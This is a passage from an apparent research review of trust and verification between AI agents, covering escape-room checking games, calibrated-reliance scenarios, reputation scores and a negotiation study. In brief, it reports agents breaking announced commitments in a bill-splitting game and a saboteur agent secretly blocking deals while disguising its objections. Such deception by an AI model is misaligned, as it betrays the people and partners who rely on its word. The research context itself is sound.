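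Observation alone rarely shows why agents act or think alike. Two agents that end a Moltbook thread in agreement may have persuaded each other, or they may run on the same model and have reached the same view separately. Hostile replies can follow a hostile opening post simply because the topic is divisive. To separate these causes, a platform would have to record which model runs each agent and randomly vary which posts each agent sees. Sales records from real markets have a similar problem, because people who pay for stronger agents may also have more money and better goods to sell. Anthropic avoided this problem by assigning Opus and Haiku at random.

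## Repeated games that measure when an agent stops checking its partner

An agent that works repeatedly with the same partner can use the partner's past results to decide how often to check its work. Because checking takes time or money, researchers can measure trust by observing when the agent chooses to check, without asking for its opinion. An agent that skips an available check is relying on the answer being right.

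### An escape room where checks cost coins

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, built a game on this principle. Four agents need a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows one part, which is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. A public record shows which agents endorse an answer to each puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password that uses the recorded answers.

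A correct password frees all the surviving agents, and each scores the coins it has left. A wrong password eliminates the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. The volunteer gets no extra reward, so each agent would rather let someone else take the risk, but they are all in danger if everyone waits.

A rough calculation shows when an agent should check its partner's answer. Suppose an agent with four coins doubts only one partner's answer, and no one else is about to volunteer. If it volunteers at once, it scores 4 when the partner is right and 0 when the partner is wrong. If it checks first, it can volunteer a correct password in the next round and score 3, but it has a one in four chance of being eliminated before then, so its expected score is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. It should check only if it thinks the partner's chance of being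 right is below 2.25/4, or about 56%.

Agents A, B and C run the model that Chen is testing. D follows a script, so Chen can choose the games in which D gives a wrong answer. The other agents are not told about these errors and can detect one only when a check produces a different answer or when a volunteer dies. A death shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

Models also differ in how cautious they are with partners they know nothing about, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless copy of itself. The copy reasons normally within a game but has no record of earlier games, while the ordinary version carries a written summary from game to game. Chen counts it as trust when the ordinary version checks its partner less than the copy does.

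### How much a reliable partner reduces checking

The table shows the average number of checks per game by A, B and C together. In the runs with memory, D was always right.

| Model | Memoryless copy | With memory and a reliable D | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% |
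| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% |

The four models that Chen considers more capable cut their checks by more than half. Gemini 2.5 Flash still checked almost six times per game, and its small reduction could be due to chance. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because Chen's main table marks the reduction as statistically significant, but the appendix says it is not. Each figure for a reliable D comes from only five runs.

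Most of the reduction did not involve checks on D's puzzle. Chen also reports the share of checks aimed at that puzzle, and multiplying this share by the total number of checks gives a rough count of checks on D per game. Without memory, GPT-5.1 checked D only about 0.2 times per game, so nearly all of its reduction of 2.4 came from checking copies of itself less. For Opus, fewer checks on D account for about 1.0 of a reduction of 3.5. The copies were also reliable, so it made sense to check them less, but the totals measure trust in the whole team more than trust in one proven partner.

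Some of the reduction may come from better coordination. One Opus agent explained its choice by saying that in earlier games "everyone escapes in a single round". A team that has settled on who volunteers finishes sooner and has fewer rounds to check anything. The models without memory usually checked the first two puzzles in round one and reached D's puzzle only in rounds two and three, so a shorter game would also reduce the checks on D.

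Chen considers a simpler explanation, that the models learn only that checks are expensive. If so, they would cut back just as much with an unreliable D. After D gave a wrong answer in the first game and right answers in the next ten, GPT-5.1 made 1.2 checks per game, compared with 0.4 when D had never failed, and Opus made 2.1, compared with 1.3. Both still checked much less than their memoryless copies. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2.8 checks per game, slightly more than its memoryless copy. Only Sonnet checked equally often whether or not D had failed, at 2.2 checks per game, so its drop from 5.3 cannot be attributed to D's clean record.

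### Whom the agents check after a failure

An agent that discovers an error can check only the partner responsible or all its partners. If it spread its checks evenly across the four puzzles, 25% would be on D.

| Model | Share of checks aimed at D: memoryless | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7% | 14% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
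| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 24% | 22% |

Chen compares the last column with the memoryless copies and concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focus on the culprit, while Opus and Sonnet become more cautious towards the whole team. The conclusion is sound for GPT-5.1, which aimed nearly half its checks at D, but weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini aimed 28% of its checks at D, which is close to an even split and looks high only because its memoryless copy almost never reached D's puzzle.

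When the last column is compared instead with the runs in which D was always right, about two-thirds of GPT-5.1's extra checks went to D, as did nearly half of Opus's and just over a third of Gemini's. By this measure, Opus singled out D at least as much as Gemini did.

A failure in the first game cannot break trust, because none has formed yet. To test for a break, Chen had D give right answers for three games and then wrong ones in games 4 and 5. Counting only the games in which D was right, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2. Three correct games had not made either model ignore later errors. However, D is a script and doesn't wait to fail until its partners have stopped checking, whereas a speaker that builds a good record in order to exploit it would.

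### Failures close together and far apart

For Opus and Sonnet, Chen also reports results for other patterns of failure, each from 10 runs of 11 games.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 12% | 2.2 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 25% | 2.2 | 25% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.3 | 37% | 2.1 | 24% |
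| 1 and 2 | 2.2 | 53% | 2.1 | 57% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.5 | 27% | 2.9 | 39% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.6 | 59% | 2.2 | 45% |

Agents suspected D much more when it failed in games 1 and 2 than when it failed in games 1 and 5, although the number of checks hardly changed. Chen suggests that the written summary is responsible, because two errors in a row are easy to record as "D is unreliable", while two separate errors may look like accidents. Another possible explanation is that one volunteer's death leaves it unclear whose answer was wrong, and a second death straight afterwards helps agents identify the source.

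An agent that simply counted successes and failures would respond to some of this difference too. If it starts with no idea how reliable D is, Bayes' rule gives it the estimate

(right answers so far + 1) / (games so far + 2)

After failures in games 1 and 2, the estimate is 25% before game 3 and 50% before game 5. After a failure in game 1 only, it is 50% before game 3 and 60% before game 4, so the agent has less reason to suspect D then. From game 6 onwards, both records contain the same number of errors, and the estimate rises from 57% to 75% before the last game, always above the checking threshold of roughly 56%. An agent that counted this way would therefore have little reason to keep checking D, wherever the errors fell.

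The two Claude models behaved differently. In games 9 to 11, Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at D after consecutive early failures, but 39% if the failures came in games 4 and 5, as though the three good games at the start had softened the effect. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with failures after a good record leading to more checks on D. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D after the later failures and 82% after early ones, while Gemini aimed 43% and 21%.

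Clustered failures do more damage than spread ones in only part of the table. Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D when D failed in games 4 and 5 than when it failed in games 1 and 5, partly because the average for games 4 and 5 includes three games before D had failed. Sonnet's share also fell when a third early failure followed the second, which is hard to explain except as noise in a small sample.

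### The cost of never trusting

An agent that checks everything loses coins and may die before it acts. The next table gives average scores per agent, out of a maximum of 4. The last two columns combine all the runs in which D sometimes failed.

| Model | Score with a reliable D | Score after failures in games 1 and 2 | Survival rate | Deaths because nobody volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 2.87 | 84% | 68% |
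| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.68 | 84% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.44 | 2.38 | 75% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 1.92 | 74% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.69 | 44% | 99% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score under every pattern of failure. Its agents died because the team kept waiting while the game eliminated them one at a time, and almost none died from a wrong password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible would not make a system safe when delay is also dangerous.

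The table does not show that distrust caused the delay. A model that is reluctant to volunteer for any reason plays longer games, and longer games give it more chances to check. The size of the loss also depends on the rules. If waiting carried no penalty and a wrong password killed the whole team, checking often might earn the highest score.

Trust helped less when the partner was less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.1 with a reliable partner but fell to second-last after two early failures. Sonnet scored lower than Gemini with a reliable partner but lost much less when the partner failed. A developer choosing between them would need to know how often the partner is likely to fail.

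### Working out the best decision

Chen's game comes without a calculated best policy, so its results can show that Opus makes fewer checks than before but not whether 1.3 checks per game is too many. Chu and Huang designed 324 scenarios for which they could calculate the best action. In each, an agent makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help it or pay for a safe alternative. The instructions state all the probabilities and prices.

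Under Chu and Huang's definition of calibrated reliance, the best action has the lowest expected cost-to-go, meaning the expected total of present and future costs. The calculation assumes that the agent makes the best choice at every later step, so it starts with the last decision and works backwards.

In one scenario, an agent has to complete a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. Its partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type, independently. The partner succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. A failure carries a penalty of 4, 8 or 12, depending on the job. A backup guarantees success for a smaller penalty of 1.80, 2.60 or 3.50, but the agent then learns nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which then becomes good or poor with equal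 probability.

If the agent delegates the first job and it succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The software change lowers this to 72.5%, which gives a 73.5% chance of success on the final job. Delegating that job costs 0.265 × 12 = 3.18 on average, less than the 3.50 cost of the backup. If the first job fails, the chance of success on the final one is 51%. Delegating it would then cost 5.88 on average, so the agent should pay for the backup.

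| First decision | First job | Second job | Final job | Expected cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 1.12 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 6.63 |
| Pay for the backup | 1.80 | 2.24 | 3.50 | 7.54 |

Delegating costs 0.91 less. Of this saving, 0.68 comes from the first job and 0.23 from what the agent learns for the final one. The result of the second job should not affect the final decision, because it concerns a different ability.

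The next table shows the share of scenarios in which each model made the best choice at all three steps. A model that picked at random from the roughly four options at each step would do this less than 2% of the time. Average regret measures how much worse a model's choices are, in expectation, than the best available ones, on a scale where 0% means always choosing the best option and 100% means always choosing the worst.

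| Model | All three decisions correct | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% |

The three lowest scores are too close together to rank with confidence. DeepSeek and Qwen also lost many scenarios because an unreadable reply ended the run and counted as an error. These losses reflect their formatting more than their judgement. Each model tried each scenario only once, so the results do not show how much its choices would vary across attempts.

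### Checks that cost more than they save

The value of a check is the amount by which it lowers later costs, before subtracting its price. The test of a junior source, mentioned earlier, costs 0.30 and lowers later costs by only 0.0462, so it raises the expected cost-to-go from 10.0086 to

10.0086 − 0.0462 + 0.30 = 10.2624

The saving would have to be about 6.5 times larger to justify the price. The mistake adds only 2.5% to the total, and a model that buys the test can still make the best decisions afterwards, as Gemini did. A developer who looked only at the outcome would probably miss the waste.

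A test can have no value even if it reveals something true about the partner. Suppose delegating a job costs 0.5 on average after a good test result and 2 after a bad one, while using a backup costs 3. The agent should delegate either way, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

Chu and Huang examined these choices in 74 scenarios where the agent could test one of two partners before one of them might be replaced. Testing was best in 42 scenarios and skipping it was best in the other 32.

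| Model | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |

Across all seven models, agents bought a test in 48% of the cases where they should have skipped it, and skipped it in only 7% of the cases where they should have bought it. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have had no value even if they were free. All but one of the 108 were of the partner that was certain to stay. The models may have chosen that partner because information about it lasts longer, but in these cases the information wasn't worth the fee.

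These agents checked too much, which is compatible with the finding that persuadees in many of the one-to-one experiments believed too much. A model that accepts an argument it cannot check may still buy a check when a prompt lists one as an option.

### Learning from ordinary work

In 15 of the scenarios where agents learn about partners from the work they give them, a slightly more expensive action was better than the one with the lowest immediate cost because it revealed more. In one, two advisers recommend different routes. Reserving both routes costs 1.837 on average in the first step, and following one adviser costs 1.860. But an agent that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, while an agent that follows one adviser learns whether that adviser was right. Following one adviser therefore reduces the total expected cost by about 0.60, from 9.282 to 8.681.

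GPT-5.6 Sol made the better long-term choice in all 15 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 12 each, and DeepSeek in nine. Qwen did so in three, Sonnet 5 in one and Haiku 4.5 in none.

Sonnet was sometimes willing to buy information. In seven cases, Chu and Huang could compare its choice of how to assign the work with a similar choice where it could buy an explicit audit instead. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, which was the best decision, but never chose the more informative way of assigning the work. Counting its checks would therefore give a misleading picture of how it learns about partners.

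### Supplying the exact probabilities

A model may choose badly because it misjudges the partner's reliability or because it uses a correct estimate poorly. To separate these causes, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, given the evidence so far.

| Model | All correct without the probabilities (of 24) | All correct with them (of 24) |
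|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 20 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 12 | 20 |

Qwen seems to have gained most, but largely because more of its replies were readable. Of its 39 pairs of decisions where both replies were valid and the history was the same, only two improved and none got worse. Haiku corrected six decisions but got five wrong that had been right. Across all seven models, 18 of 396 such pairs improved and 10 got worse.

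Better estimates of reliability are therefore not enough to fix these errors. Haiku still had to use a probability to choose between actions with different prices and consequences, and it often chose wrongly. Most of the other models had already made nearly all of these decisions correctly, so the test could not have shown a large benefit for them.

### Does stated trust match behaviour?

Asking an agent how much it trusts a partner would be easier than setting up a game. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents' answers match their behaviour. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and always paired each model with a copy of itself. It tried 24 ways of building trust, including friendly small talk, scripted conversations between supposed gaming partners, and a system prompt describing the partner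 as a trusted colleague.

They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, with investment games, and by counting how often the partner changed the model's answer to a contentious question. The partner made the same argument whichever strategy they had used to build trust. All the strategies made the models easier to persuade on average, but the ones that raised persuasion most were not the ones that raised questionnaire scores or investments. Correlations between the kinds of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative.

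A developer who relied on the questionnaire would have missed two changes in DeepSeek-V3's behavior. Small talk hardly changed the model's answers but made it much easier to persuade. When large sums were at stake, it also invested less after some of the attempts to build trust.

The partner in these experiments had done nothing to earn trust, so there was no correct level of trust for the models to report. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave models a track record to judge. They first asked each model to rate its trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100. In a separate test, they showed the model ten past predictions by each, along with the correct answers, and had it bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%.

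In 2024, all eight models rated the human higher than the algorithm, by 5 to 31 points on average. They trusted the algorithm even less when the prompt called it an LLM agent. Yet most bet on the algorithm too often, even when the human had the better record. Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next table converts their statistical estimates into the probability that a model bets on the better predictor in a typical task.

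| Models | When the human is better | When the algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The newer models mostly followed the record, and their remaining preference for the algorithm could be due to chance. The mismatch between ratings and bets also shrank and slightly reversed, because they tended to rate the algorithm higher. Results from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how current agents weigh a simple record.

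Agents' stated trust can also change with their partners' behavior during a repeated game. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents announced their moves before making them, then rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 after every round. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 agents all broke their word in the first round but mostly kept it afterwards, and their average rating rose from 1.00 to 2.92. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word at least 90% of the time throughout, and their ratings stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2. Shi and colleagues add that the ratings were not always well calibrated.

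So stated trust is more informative when the agent has seen what its partner does, but it still may not predict the agent's next action. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, found that older models playing human characters often behaved differently in an investment game from how they had predicted they would. The most direct test would be to ask an agent to rate its trust in a partner and then let it pay to check that partner, but none of these experiments did both.

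### Do more capable models calibrate better?

Bo and colleagues provide the most direct support for this claim because they compared larger and smaller models from the same developers. The larger models chose the better predictor more often in both 2024 and 2026, but the task required little more than counting which predictor had been right more often.

Chen's results are harder to interpret. Chen considers the four models that cut their checks most to be more capable, but doesn't rank the models with a common test of ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash also belongs to an older generation than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the difference between them may be due to age as well as size. GPT-5.4-mini made few checks to begin with and reduced them less than Opus and Sonnet did, but it scored higher than both with a reliable partner. After D failed in the first two games, GPT-5.4-mini also scored higher than Gemini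 3.1 Pro.

Chu and Huang's best model was nearly perfect, but among the others, larger or newer models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 5 bought more needless tests than the smaller and older Haiku 4.5, and almost six times as many as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6 Luna is from a newer generation than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of scenarios in which it made all three decisions correctly was 22 percentage points lower.

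Some of these models responded to the evidence in the right direction but still chose the wrong level of protection. Chu and Huang gave each model 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about a partner. The best action changed between the two histories in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its action in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 31 of the 36.

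In one pair, the agent had to choose a contract. After the partner passed a quality check, the agent should have kept the ordinary contract, and after a failure it should have moved to a more expensive one that rewards performance. Sonnet chose the performance contract after the pass and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure. Chen's method would count this as trust that responds properly to experience, because Sonnet was more cautious after the failure, even though Sonnet paid for too much protection in both cases.

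## Giving agents an explicit record of whom to trust

In the escape-room game, agents showed their trust by checking less, and they kept only a summary of earlier games in their own words. A developer can instead give each agent a numerical score for every partner and update it after each interaction. Researchers can then measure the accuracy of the scores separately from how well the agents use them.

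### The beta reputation system

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed one of the simplest scores, the beta reputation system, in 2002. It counts a partner's good and bad dealings and calculates

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A new partner therefore starts at 0.5. This is the same estimate that Bayes' rule gave for the scripted partner in the escape room.

A partner with four good dealings and one bad one scores 5/7, or 0.71. After two more failures, it scores 5/9, or 0.56. The score falls slowly because an old success counts as much as a recent failure. The system can correct this by discounting old evidence, for example by multiplying both counts by 0.9 before adding each new dealing. The table assumes that the four good dealings came first.

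| Dealings so far | Score without discount | Score with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Four good | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Four good, then one bad | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Four good, then two bad | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Four good, then three bad | 0.56 | 0.49 |

With the discount, the order of events matters. A partner that failed once and then succeeded four times scores 0.73, while one that succeeded four times and then failed scores 0.67. Without the discount, both score 0.71. The discount also keeps the total evidence below the equivalent of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 dealings, so even a partner that never fails scores below 11/12, or about 0.92.

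Two other forerunners are TRAVOS and FIRE. TRAVOS uses past interactions to estimate the probability that a partner is trustworthy. FIRE combines an agent's own experience with the partner's role, witness reports and certified references.

### A saboteur in twenty negotiations

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language model agents can build and use such scores. Five agents represented organisations such as a delivery company, a transport department and a couriers' guild. They had to settle five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals. Each party privately scored the options and had a minimum score, which it also received if the talks failed. The agents took turns proposing a deal for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passed if four of the five accepted it, counting the proposer.

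One of the five agents secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each negotiation had at least seven deals that met the minimum of all four honest parties, so those four could always reach a deal without the saboteur, but only if they all voted together. The same agents met 20 times over different projects, and the researchers repeated the series ten times for each condition. Only the trust scores carried over from one negotiation to the next.

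After each negotiation, every agent read the public transcript and scored its partners in one of three ways. Under the beta system, the agent counted each partner's good and bad events, and ordinary code calculated the score. A good event was when the partner accepted an offer that met its own stated conditions, and a bad one was when it demanded an option but rejected it once offered. Being firm did not by itself count as either. Each negotiation added one unit of evidence, split in proportion to the good and bad events, so three good events and one bad one added 0.75 to the good count and 0.25 to the bad count.

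Under the rubric, the agent calculated five measures, such as how often a partner's rejection was decisive and how much support its proposals attracted, and chose how to weight them. Under the free-form method, it chose its own criteria. Both methods blended the latest assessment with the old score:

new score = 0.7 × old score + 0.3 × latest assessment

An assessment identifies the saboteur if it scores the saboteur below every honest partner. Random scores would do this 25% of the time, because each agent has four partners. By the fifth negotiation, 82.5% to 100% of assessments identified the saboteur in the main version, which had two hard bargainers among the honest parties. The next table averages over all 20 negotiations. The ranges cover agents with and without instructions on how to use their scores.

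| Scoring method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% |
| Rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% |
| Beta system | 89.5–95.4% | 89.5–95.4% |

(The beta system's range is for both models together.)

The beta system was never the most accurate, but it was the only method that stayed above 89% throughout. It worked mainly by raising the honest partners' scores to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed near the starting value, between 0.42 and 0.51, because the saboteur disguised its objections well enough that agents recorded little against it. A rule such as "distrust anyone below 0.5" would therefore have missed the saboteur in some conditions, but comparing the partners' scores revealed it.

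Free-form scores also depended on the role of the agent giving them. With instructions, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average of 0.56, while its more flexible agents gave it 0.31. In their reasoning, the hard bargainers often described constant rejection as predictable and reliable. The rubric and the beta system largely removed this difference because they gave every agent the same definition of trust.

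### More accurate scores, few extra deals

Sarker and colleagues used two mixes of honest parties. One had two hard bargainers and two flexible agents, and the other had one hard bargainer and three flexible agents. They told hard bargainers to reject a merely acceptable deal unless there was good evidence that the others would offer nothing better. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, with ranges across the three scoring methods.

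| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Scores only | 47.0–53.0 | 43.0–48.5 | 41.0–46.5 | 35.5–45.0 |
| Scores with instructions | 45.0–50.5 | 42.5–52.5 | 50.5–53.5 | 58.0–68.5 |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, with instructions | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Random scores, with instructions | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

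Scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate for either model. When the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, Grok's rate was 9 to 23 points higher than with no scores. The honest parties also gained, with their average benefit above their minimum rising by 43% to 45% in the best cases with one hard bargainer.

Gemini identified the saboteur at least as well as Grok overall, but its agreement rate rose by at most 16 points, and hardly at all with two hard bargainers. The instructions made little difference to Gemini. With one hard bargainer, its agreement rate rose by 6.5 to 12 points with scores alone and by 6 to 16 points with scores and instructions. The gains from scores alone could be due to chance, but they are large enough that the claim that agents need instructions rests mainly on Grok's results.

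Other models had less to gain from scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, both in reasoning mode, already reached a deal in about 95% of negotiations without them. Some models without reasoning also agreed often, but mostly by accepting deals that were worse than no deal.

### What the controls rule out

Instructions about trust could raise agreement even if the scores were useless, perhaps by encouraging agents to settle. To test this, Sarker and colleagues gave agents the instructions but fixed every score at 0.5. Compared with using no scores, agreement fell by 5 to 5.5 points in three of the four cases and rose by 3.5 in the other. Real scores did better than fixed ones in all 12 comparisons, so the instructions alone cannot explain the gains.

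Fixed scores are the same for every partner, however, and agents may just need some reason to prefer one partner to another. A further control used scores that varied at random, which changed agreement by between −3 and +10 points compared with no scores. None of these changes was statistically significant, and real scores did better than random ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the 10-point rise came from Grok with one hard bargainer, the same case in which real scores brought the 23-point gain, so perhaps not all of that gain came from knowing who the saboteur was.

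The instructions might also have helped by leading agents to form better scores. The replay control gave agents with instructions the scores that Grok's agents had formed without instructions. These are the agreement rates with one hard bargainer.

| Scoring method | Scores only | Same scores, replayed with instructions | Scores formed and used with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta system | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
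| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Using the same scores differently raised agreement by 25 points on average, out of a total increase of 25.8 points, so better scores explain very little of the improvement. Similarly, with free-form scoring, Grok agents that gave everyone a starting trust score of 0.1 identified the saboteur 14 points more often than those that started at 0.9, but reached about the same number of deals.

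Sarker and colleagues measure the unused value of the scores with the trust-agreement gap, which is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores under the best possible instructions, minus its actual rate. Nobody can test every instruction, but any instruction that raises the rate gives a minimum for the gap. For the beta system, that minimum is 66.0 − 35.5 = 30.5 points, so better use of the same scores would have turned at least 47% of the failed negotiations into agreements.

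Grok reached a deal 45.5% of the time with no scores, so about 10 of those 30.5 points only reverse an apparent loss. With two hard bargainers, the minimum gap was 3.5 to 8 points, which chance could explain. The firm evidence for a gap therefore comes from one model in one of the two groups.

### Why agents that spotted the saboteur still blocked deals

The agents' private reasoning helps explain the gap. In many failed negotiations, an honest party proposed a deal that met every honest party's minimum, but one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting it. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations and up to 48% of Grok's.

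Two rejections were enough to block a deal, so if the saboteur is certain to reject, a single honest rejection blocks it. An honest party that distrusts the saboteur should therefore be more careful about voting no. Honest parties that cast the deciding rejection mentioned this in only 0.8% of cases. One Gemini agent concluded the opposite, that the saboteur's vote would block the deal "regardless of my vote".

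Suppose a hard bargainer gets 62 if the talks fail and is offered a deal worth 77, but hopes for one worth 92. Rejecting the offer makes sense only if the chance of getting the better deal later is above (77 − 62)/(92 − 62), or 50%. The better deal would have to satisfy all three other honest parties, since the saboteur will never accept. Without scores, fewer than half of the negotiations ended in any deal, so holding out was usually the worse choice.

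Agents used their scores mostly to judge whoever was proposing. Without scores, they discussed the proposer's credibility in about 2% of votes. With scores, Grok agents did so in 91% to 99% of votes and Gemini agents in 20% to 63%. This made agents suspicious of the saboteur's offers, but a negotiation succeeds only if someone accepts an honest offer. With instructions, Grok's hard bargainers more often argued that they should settle with partners they trusted because the saboteur would keep blocking. When a Gemini agent's refusal decided the outcome, it ignored or set aside its scores in 74% to 94% of cases.

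### Inferring reliability from past answers

When agents answer questions together, their past answers can serve as the record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that small models make little use of such a record unless forced to. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters to answer a question after seeing two peers' answers to it and to five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. In the test, the researchers swapped the two, so the peer with the perfect record now gave the wrong answer.

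A model that relied on the record should have done much worse after the swap. But when the peers explained their reasoning, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on coding questions rose slightly, from 86.5% to 89.2%. It was judging the current messages and ignoring the record. This might be a good policy if the model could check the reasoning itself, but it had mainly learned to choose between its peers, and its accuracy fell to 32.4% when both were wrong.

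Epistemic Context Learning separates judging the peers from answering the question. The model first receives only the peers' past answers and writes an assessment of their reliability. It then receives that assessment, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. Because the model assesses the peers before it receives their current answers, it cannot rate a peer as trustworthy just for giving a plausible-sounding answer.

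In the main version, the model must name the most reliable peer at the end of the history stage. Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the right peer and a separate reward for the right final answer. Separating the history from the new question also matters for training. When Qwen2.5 3B saw the two together and received both rewards, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. It had learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

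The hardest test used four peers, all played by the same model. One was always right, and the other three gave wrong answers with subtle errors. The table shows results when the peers gave answers without reasons. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Random guessing would give a recognition rate of 25%.

| Model | Named the reliable peer, GPQA | Named the reliable peer, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy without history, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy with the method, MMLU-Pro |
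|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (trained) | 52.5% | 96.7% | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3 8B (trained) | 40.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.0% | 98.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.8% |

The history did not show which past answers were right. To rate its peers, a model had to solve the old questions itself, which explains why the small models struggled on GPQA. A weak agent has the most to gain from knowing whom to trust, but without outside feedback it is the least able to find out. The GPQA test had 40 questions, so the 8B model's 40% is only slightly above the range that random guessing could plausibly produce.

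The two-stage method did not always require training. On MMLU-Pro, the 4B model scored 84.4% with this method before training and 82.2% after it, a difference of two questions out of 90. The 8B model improved from 70.0% to 83.3% with training.

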